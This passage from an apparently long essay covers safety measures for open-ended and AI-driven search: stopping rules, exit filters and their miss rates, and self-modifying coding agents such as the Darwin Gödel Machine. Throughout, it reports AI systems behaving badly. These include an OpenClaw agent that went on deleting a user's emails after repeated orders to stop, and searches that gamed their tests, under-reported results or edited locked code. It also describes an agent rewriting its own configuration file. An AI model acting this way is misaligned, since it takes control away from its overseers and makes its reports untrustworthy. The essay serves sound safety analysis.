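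The models' final scores improved by less than the 16-fold gain in efficiency, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions, and it found none with a component entirely new to the research literature. The models were mostly getting faster at tuning and combining known methods.

The eight tasks also had clear scores, which an open-ended search may lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, both tested models' multipliers fell by roughly half. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The two multipliers also fell by similar proportions, so there was no evidence that efficiency would grow more slowly without a visible score.

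This growth matters most when a designer relies on a small budget for safety. In the example with 100 niches, five evaluations carry a 4.9 per cent risk of hitting the forbidden one. If being 16 times as efficient simply meant 16 times as many draws, the same budget would give 80 draws and a risk of 55 per cent. But in practice a better model is more efficient because it wastes fewer trials, not because it makes more random ones. It could reach the forbidden niche sooner or be better at avoiding it, depending on what it was looking for.

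Efficiency gains come mainly from replacing one model with another, so a designer can keep a budget from loosening by staying with the same version, or by measuring a new version's efficiency and reducing the budget before switching. A review schedule can loosen in the same way. If a search does 16 times as much work in a week, each weekly review has to cover 16 times as much work.

### When the stop fails

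A stopping rule is useful only if the program stops. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to go through her email inbox. According to her post, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent started deleting emails even though she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and then wait for her approval.

Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, telling it not to do that at 6:01, and ordering it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she rushed to the computer it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she ended its processes there.

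Yue explained that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, in which the program condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction to wait for approval was lost. The same set-up had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, and she called relying on it a "rookie mistake". The test showed only that the agent followed the instruction while the instruction was still in its working memory.

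This is one person's account of one incident, and the explanation is her own. Fortune (2026) and Sheth and colleagues describe the same incident, so they don't add a second case. OpenClaw was also carrying out a task for a user, not running an open-ended search. The incident still shows why a designer should not rely on asking an agent to stop. A request works only if the agent receives it and acts on it, and ending the process requires neither.

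Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved an approval rule to its memory. That might help the instruction survive another compaction, but the agent would still have to follow it. A limit in the email service, such as requiring a person to confirm after ten deletions, would apply whether or not the agent followed the rule. Designers should also test stopping the agent during a long run under full load, from the device they would use in an emergency.

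Stopping is easiest to reverse when everything is kept in one place. *The stagnation paradox* recounts that Lenski's laboratory froze its populations after about 73,500 generations because of the COVID-19 pandemic and later thawed them. *Return of the coli*, a post on the website of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), reports that after a period in Texas, the experiment restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at generation 82,000.

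Stopping a search is not necessarily final, because anyone with a copy of its archive and program can start it again. Stopping it also does nothing about results that people have already copied. A copied program, for example, can keep running after the designer switches off the original machine.

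## Filtering the results before they are used

Designers who cannot predict or steer a search can still inspect its results. One proposal is to let the search run freely on an isolated computer and release only the results that pass a check. This requires someone to recognise harmful results, but not to predict them.

### A check at the exit or inside the search

An exit filter checks results before release and does not affect the search. If the same check also decides which candidates reproduce, as a minimal criterion does, it becomes a selection pressure, and the search builds on the check's mistakes.

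*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, compares testing AI models after training with training them to pass the test. Suppose 10 per cent of the available training methods produce a model with the aims its developers want, and a test passes 90 per cent of these good models and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If the developers train 100 models and test them only at the end, 9 good models and 9 bad ones pass, so a passing model has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If they instead train every model to pass, and a bad model needs only a tiny change to do so, nearly all the models will pass, and the chance that a passing model is good probably falls back to 10 per cent.

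How much it helps to save a test for the end depends on how many models are good and how well the test picks them out. If 1 per cent of models are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes still has only about a 2 per cent chance of being good. A commenter added that the training methods may all work or all fail together, in which case choosing among them achieves little. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some tests are more useful in training and others are more useful when saved for the end.

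Evolutionary search has long produced candidates that passed a test without serving its purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. In one, a program called GenProg was used to evolve a repair for faulty sorting software. The test checked whether the output was in order, so a repair that made the software return an empty list passed, because an empty list has no items out of order. In another, a researcher bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their lowest block rose. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but the creatures were tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

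In both cases, people recognised the fault once they looked at what the candidate did instead of at its score. This is a good argument for an exit check that measures something different from the test inside the search. However, the collection includes only faults that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how many escape inspection. Evolving programs have also come to behave differently when they are being tested.

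Searches driven by language models have the same problem. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a search for faster programs for graphics processors. The search kept a new program only if it scored better on a set of test configurations, and the researchers held back another configuration for one final check of the winner. Selection alone produced programs that exploited the tests, without anyone asking the models to cheat. In *Vulcan* (2025), programs for managing a computer's cache appeared to improve by 3 to 5.1 per cent, partly because they under-reported how much extra data they stored. In a long run described in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the search eventually changed code that was meant to be locked.

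Such exploits are common but not universal. An audit of 90 runs in *AgenticEvolve* found none that had reached the hidden test cases, even though error messages often revealed where the evaluation program was stored. Two runs did misuse error messages to get extra information from the evaluation. Even with no breach of the hidden test cases in 90 runs, the true breach rate could still be about 3 per cent.

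A check inside the search can also be very useful if it measures exactly what the designer wants. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) searched for numerical versions of operations from calculus. When the language model received full feedback from a verifier, a separate external check accepted 55 per cent of its programs, compared with 13 per cent for random search. The designer can get both benefits by using one test to guide the search and a different one to filter the final results.

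The search then has to run without using the exit test, which is easy to get wrong. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Researchers normally use test data only once, to measure the finished method, but both systems used the test results to choose which experiment to pursue or report. When Luo and colleagues swapped the test results so that the candidate that did worst in training looked best, one system picked that candidate in 49 per cent of 200 trials, up from 0 per cent. A designer can also let the exit test influence the search by adjusting the search after each rejection until more of its output passes.

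### How errors add up over a long run

Suppose a search produces 10,000 results, 1 per cent of them are harmful, and the exit filter misses 2 per cent of the harmful ones. Of the 100 harmful results, two are expected to pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − h · m)ᴺ

where h is the share of results that are harmful, m is the filter's miss rate and N is the number of results. Here that is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.02)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. A filter that catches 98 per cent of harmful results will therefore probably let one out. The table shows what happens with longer runs and a worse filter.

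| Results produced | Harmful results released, 2% missed | Chance of at least one | Harmful results released, 20% missed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 2 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 86% | 20 | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 20 | Over 99.99% | 200 | Over 99.99% |

To keep the chance of releasing any harmful result at 1 per cent over 10,000 results, the filter could miss only about one in 10,000 of the harmful ones. This would be difficult to show because it would take so many tests. If the filter misses none of the known harmful examples it is tested on, a designer needs 149 examples to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 2 per cent, but about 30,000 to be as confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000.

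The filter's errors are unlikely to be independent in an evolutionary search, because related candidates share faults. In an extreme case, all 100 harmful results share one flaw, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the filter cannot detect it. The filter still releases two harmful results on average, but the chance that it releases any falls to 2 per cent, and if it releases one, it releases all 100.

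A filter may miss more harmful results when the search produces new kinds of harm, because designers can test it only on kinds they already know. If 90 harmful results are familiar and the filter misses 2 per cent of them, while 10 are of a new kind and it misses half, it releases 6.8 harmful results on average, compared with 2 if all 100 were familiar. A miss rate measured early in the run may therefore underestimate the rate later.

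A strict filter also rejects harmless results. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless results, it sets aside 495 of them along with 98 harmful ones. People could examine those 593 results, but they would not see the two harmful results that passed.

### Staged tests

Designers often run several checks in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. *EvoPINN* (2026), which evolves algorithms for neural networks that solve physics problems, first rejects programs that differ from their parents only in names, formatting or constants. It then tests whether the remaining programs run. These checks are part of the search because they determine which programs it keeps.

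*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a more elaborate sequence for an AI research agent. In its autonomous mode, one agent chooses a problem and writes a program to score solutions. A part of the system that the agents cannot change tests the scoring program on cases with known answers. A second agent then looks for invalid solutions that the scoring program would accept. After the search, another agent checks the best solution without seeing the scoring program.

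One of these audits rejected a task because the record to beat was out of date. But in another run the score pointed the wrong way, and none of the checks caught it. Across the project, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration. Ganesan's system therefore keeps a score that no agent sees for tasks with hidden data.

A second filter helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first, but adds nothing if it misses the same results. If two filters each miss 2 per cent independently, together they miss 0.04 per cent, which reduces the chance of a release in the 10,000-result example from 86 per cent to about 4 per cent.

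### Measured error rates

The best recent measurements come from automated review of research papers. They concern faulty research rather than dangerous designs, so they are only a rough guide to how well a filter would recognise harm.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and tested twelve review systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for four kinds of methodological fault in AI-generated projects, half of which had the fault. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared automated reviewers with the decisions of a major conference.

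| Check | Passed or missed what it should have stopped | Stopped what it should have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, best system, astrophysics | 29% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, best system, machine learning | 19% | – |
| Litvak, best system | 29% | Not measured |
| Luo and colleagues, paper only | 53% | 44% |
| Luo and colleagues, paper, logs and code | 22% | 30% |
| Yamada and colleagues, automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% |
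| Yamada and colleagues, human reviewers, 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, automated reviewer | 52% | 24% |

Every miss rate is far above the 2 per cent in the example. The two planted-error studies show what one system can find in a single paper, and the planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

Yamada and colleagues describe their automated reviewer as comparable to human reviewers, and both have a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on good and bad papers) of 66 per cent. But they make opposite mistakes. The automated reviewer passed half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers turned away half of the acceptable ones. For a release filter, turning away good papers is much safer than passing bad ones.

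What a reviewer can see matters as much as how good the reviewer is. When Luo and colleagues gave a model only the finished paper, it was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised this to 74 per cent. One experiment suggests that this is because a paper can leave out how a system got its results. The researchers had randomly changed a fifth of the answers in a data set, so no method should have scored much above 80 per cent, yet one system reported 100 per cent in two runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

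Familiarity with the subject also helps. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 58 per cent of false claims about cited work in machine-learning papers but 18 per cent in astrophysics papers. Some of the machine-learning errors were easier, but most of the models' advantage there seems to come from better knowledge of the field. A system that had to read the cited papers did about equally well in both fields, catching 53 and 47 per cent. This is indirect evidence that filters will do worse on novel results, and it suggests relying on measurements rather than a model's memory.

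The best of the eleven reviewing systems on Litvak's leaderboard found 71 of the 100 errors, and all eleven together found 93. But if the systems had missed errors independently, there would have been less than a 2 per cent chance of even one error escaping them all. Seven did, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

### The cost of review and the use of samples

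Automated review is cheap enough to cover every result in many searches. Among the systems whose costs Zubeldia and colleagues estimated, those that weren't free cost between $0.33 and $2.41 per paper. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper. Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost about $50 per paper and found fewer errors overall, but more that no other system caught. Reviewing 10,000 papers would cost about $3,000 with GPT-5.5 and $500,000 with Refine.ink.

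Human review is harder to scale. *FARS* (2026) recruited researchers to assess 166 papers written by an automated system, but only 55 of the 88 selected reviewers submitted any reviews, and 26 papers received none. A single favourable review was also weak evidence that a paper was good. Of the 45 papers with one review, 14 reached an average rating of 6, compared with 2 of the 95 papers with two or three reviews.

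A language model that judges results in place of a person may score them inconsistently. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports that one model, asked repeatedly to score the same program, gave scores across the full range. Reading every program by hand was also impractical because the search produced hundreds of them.

Inspecting a random sample takes less work but gives less protection. If 100 of 10,000 results are harmful, a sample of 100 will probably include at least one, which may be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If the filter then leaves only two harmful results among roughly 10,000, a sample of the same size has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. Sampling can estimate how common a fault is, but it can't show that the uninspected results are safe.

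### When release is not the only danger

An exit filter excludes results without steering the search. It can control what is released if the harm is recognisable, the search cannot get around the filter, and the designer has measured how often the filter misses harm in results like those the search now produces. But it cannot prevent harm that happens before release, and no test catches every harmful result.

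Just running a candidate can do damage. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolving program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs. An isolated computer with a spare copy of the files would have limited the damage, but isolation doesn't stop a real robot from breaking itself. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warn in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that even testing an AI with at least human-level intelligence may be unsafe.

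Knowledge of a result may also be dangerous. Suppose a search for useful chemicals finds a poison. The filter can block its release, but the formula remains in the archive and the logs, and the reviewer has read it. Luo and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the full logs and code, which improves detection but spreads such knowledge further. The designer would have to restrict access to the records as well as the results. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest learning from biodefence researchers, who must balance secrecy against the public's need for safety information, though they caution that the lessons may not carry over to computer searches.

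A filter cannot screen for a property that none of its tests measure. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from agents that work in simulation but fail in the real world. A filter that tests these agents only in the same simulator would pass them. Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that an open-ended search might invent new kinds of learning system that take enormous effort to understand. Inspectors would then have difficulty knowing which properties to test.

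Designers can avoid relying on a test by deciding in advance to release nothing. Yamada and colleagues did this when they submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop. They had planned to withdraw all three whatever the reviewers decided, and they withdrew the one that scored high enough for acceptance.

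## Case reports from agents that modify themselves

An agent that can program might be able to edit the rules of its own search, because those rules are code too, whereas a robot in Lehman and Stanley's maze could not edit the novelty threshold for entering the archive. Systems whose agents rewrite themselves steer the search in several ways at once, and their designers have to decide which of these the agents may change.

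The idea of an agent that modifies itself is older than language models. In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. *Goedel Machines* addresses the worry that such a program would swap its utility function for a bogus one that promised large, easy rewards. The program would first have to prove that the swap was useful according to its present utility function. This requirement protects the goal, even though the program is free to edit it.

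In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so recent systems test each change instead. Tests don't protect the goal the way a proof would, because an agent that could edit its own test could raise its score by making the test easier.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that starts with one simple coding agent. The agent is a language model with a small program around it, which gives the model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Agents can rewrite this program, including its prompts, tools and way of working, but not the model. Each round has four steps:

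1. The search picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that solve many tasks and have few working offspring.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents take a longer test.
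4. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step is a minimal criterion. In a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software, about 51 per cent of the child agents could still edit code.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Suppose one agent solves half its tasks and has four such children. Its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. An agent that solves 30 per cent and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

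The Darwin Gödel Machine still relies partly on an objective. Agents with higher benchmark scores are more likely to have offspring, although every agent below a perfect score has some chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the exploration as open-ended, but they accept that a truly open-ended process would not be tied to a single objective. They suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

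### Gains, costs and comparisons

The system ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench and, separately, on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The table compares it with versions that lacked one of its parts.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
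| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading human-designed open-source agent, which scored 51 per cent on the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the score rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad modification held back everything that followed. With the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Self-modification seems to matter too, but less. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap of about 10 points is probably not luck. The comparison favours the full system in one respect, because its SWE-bench run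 cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

Some of the gains depended on the language model. The program evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two other models by little more than one point.

One of the modifications that led to the best SWE-bench agent added a check that made the agent try again if a proposed repair changed only test files and not the main source code. Agents that cannot change what steers the search can still add similar checks to their own work.

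### Which levers the agents can change

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change how the archive was maintained or how parents were selected, mainly because they expected that evolving these parts as well could take exponentially more computing to reach the same results. They noted that an agent could in principle edit these rules, but left this for future work, along with letting agents retrain the language model. They also suggested exploring a part of the system that no agent could modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest.

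The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parents based on the share of tasks passed by an agent and all its descendants together. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses had a correlation of only 0.29 with the best result among an agent's descendants.

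Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants pass 20 of 100. Its rating is 50/160, or 31 per cent. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its descendants pass 60 of 100, so its rating is 84/160, or 53 per cent. The search is more likely to pick B, although A itself scored higher. An adjusted version of this rating, which left out the results closest to the one it had to predict, correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's result.

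The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search used less than half the processor time, but it also schedules its tests differently, so the new rule may not be the reason. People wrote that rule, and the agents can't edit it.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which catalogues such systems, describes another successor, Group-Evolving Agents. The worst of its top five agents scored 58.3 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best. Its agents share their experience, which may help them repair faults quickly. However, a fault that spread this way would not show up in a family tree.

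*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can edit the procedure that improves them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for finding improvements, and those instructions never change. A hyperagent contains both the program that does the tasks and the program that proposes changes, and it can rewrite either. The table shows median scores over five runs for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and for writing reward functions that train a simulated robot.

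| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Hyperagents did not significantly outperform the version that people had adapted by hand. The experiment does show that a process can change its own improvement procedure and benefit from the change.

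The changes also carried over to a new subject. The researchers froze improvement procedures that had evolved on the first two kinds of task and used them to produce agents that grade mathematics. The median score rose from 0 to 0.630 within 50 rounds, while the original procedure made no progress. Some evolved procedures kept performance statistics and written notes on what went wrong in earlier rounds. A fault in an evolved procedure might carry over too, so testing it on one subject would not be enough.

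| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's prompts, tools and way of working | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Instructions fixed | Instructions fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, with a new rule | Fixed, except in a preliminary experiment |
| Archive upkeep | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
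| Benchmark tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

In a preliminary experiment, hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues report early signs that hyperagents can rediscover and adapt known search strategies. It is not yet known whether they can reliably beat rules written by people. The agent in Organon could rewrite its rule for what to keep in the archive, but it was searching for better programs as measured by a fixed score.

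None of these systems lets agents change how the search scores them. In *Hyperagents*, the reasons for this include safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable.

### Reported failures

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent raised its score without doing the intended work. Two other reports describe agents outside this kind of experiment.

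One case report describes an OpenClaw agent whose nightly job added instructions to its own configuration file, SOUL.md. People noticed only two weeks later, by which time the job could have edited the file 14 times. Unlike the agent that deleted Yue's emails, which had lost an instruction, this one saved new instructions to a lasting file, so they could affect everything it did afterwards.

The story is poorly documented. Sheth and colleagues take it from a 2026 post by CrewClaw about setting permissions for OpenClaw agents. They don't give the wording of the new instructions, include a log of the changes or describe any harm that followed. The email incident, by comparison, has a named user and a screenshot. The story is still plausible, because users can install "Self-Evolve" skills that let an agent change its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking. If this agent had such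 a skill, it was using a permission its user had given it, and this was mainly a failure of supervision.

The other report concerns Moltbook, an online community of AI agents. Sheth and colleagues say that the agents' behaviour drifted over time and responded to incentives, citing *MoltNet*, a 2026 study of the site by Feng and colleagues. A study is a better kind of source than a post about permissions, but Sheth and colleagues mention the finding only briefly and give no figures for the size or speed of the drift.

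Drift in a live community is also hard to explain. Agents may have changed in response to one another, or their owners may have rewritten their instructions or switched to another language model. New agents joining could also shift average behaviour, even if no individual agent changed. Observing the site does not separate these causes, but an experimenter could do so by copying the community and restarting it with the same agents, as in the replay experiments.

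### Two readings of the evidence

The laboratory reports can be taken as evidence that precautions work. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. It kept a lineage log of which agent produced which and what code changed each time, so a person can trace a fault to the change that introduced it and return to an earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour, and they did not deploy the agents in real software projects. They noticed the agent that had gained its score improperly, and the fault stayed inside the experiment.

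*Hyperagents* describes similar precautions and makes the logs public, including prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures. By contrast, the change to OpenClaw's configuration apparently went unnoticed for two weeks.

More worryingly, the developers may have found only the faults they thought to check for. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes improvements can see the benchmark's private tests, so an agent could have gained points by storing the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes and found no sign of this. That is useful evidence about stored answers, but we can learn little from it about other faults, such as a change that makes an agent mishandle files that no test covers.

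Anyone inspecting one SWE-bench run would also have at least 2,850 logs to read, since 80 children would attempt 10 tasks each and about 41 of them would attempt 50 more. At ten minutes each, this would take about 475 hours. Reading only the code changes would be much quicker, but the effect of a change is not always clear from the code.

People have long had to correct self-modifying programs by hand. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Such correction works only while a person can understand the changes and keep up with them. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could eventually evolve far faster than people can audit them.

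Both readings are partly right. The precautions kept a known kind of fault under control in small experiments, but nobody knows how many other faults went unnoticed. Lineage logs are valuable in either case, because someone who later discovers a new kind of fault can search old logs for it and identify every descendant that might have inherited it, instead of having to start again.

But a lineage log shows the order of changes, not which of them caused a later behaviour. Rerunning a step may not identify the cause either, because the language models' output is partly random and the same parent can produce a different child. Sheth and colleagues add that small early changes can have cascading effects, which makes a later result harder to attribute.

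Logs will also be harder to read if agents begin to retrain their language models. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the program around a model are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model itself. They are also easier to inspect. A reviewer can read a few lines of new code and see that they make an agent retry a task, but can't tell from millions of altered numbers inside a model what the model will do differently.

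A better test of the precautions would be to plant faults in some agents, including faults the reviewers have no reason to expect, and count how many the reviewers find. A high detection rate would support the view that logs and inspection are enough, at least for those kinds of faults.

### How often failures happen

A case report can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. One report of an agent adding to its own instructions, among so many users, could mean that this almost never happens or that hardly anybody checks the instruction file. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents could edit their configuration, how long they ran, and how many of their users would have noticed a change.

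Sheth and colleagues also selected incidents to support their argument that safety work must come before deployment, which is reasonable in a position paper but doesn't give a representative sample. Developers who describe their own systems may have the opposite bias, and neither kind of report includes failures that nobody noticed.

Case reports also rarely isolate a cause. If an agent with broad permissions, a long memory and a nightly schedule changes its own instructions, a designer can't tell from that one case which of the three to restrict. An experimenter would have to run many copies of the agent and remove one of these features at a time.

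The public logs from *Hyperagents* are a better starting point because they cover repeated runs under known settings. Other researchers could define a fault in advance and count how many runs contain it. But each version has only five runs, so even if none contained the fault, the true rate could be as high as 45 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence.
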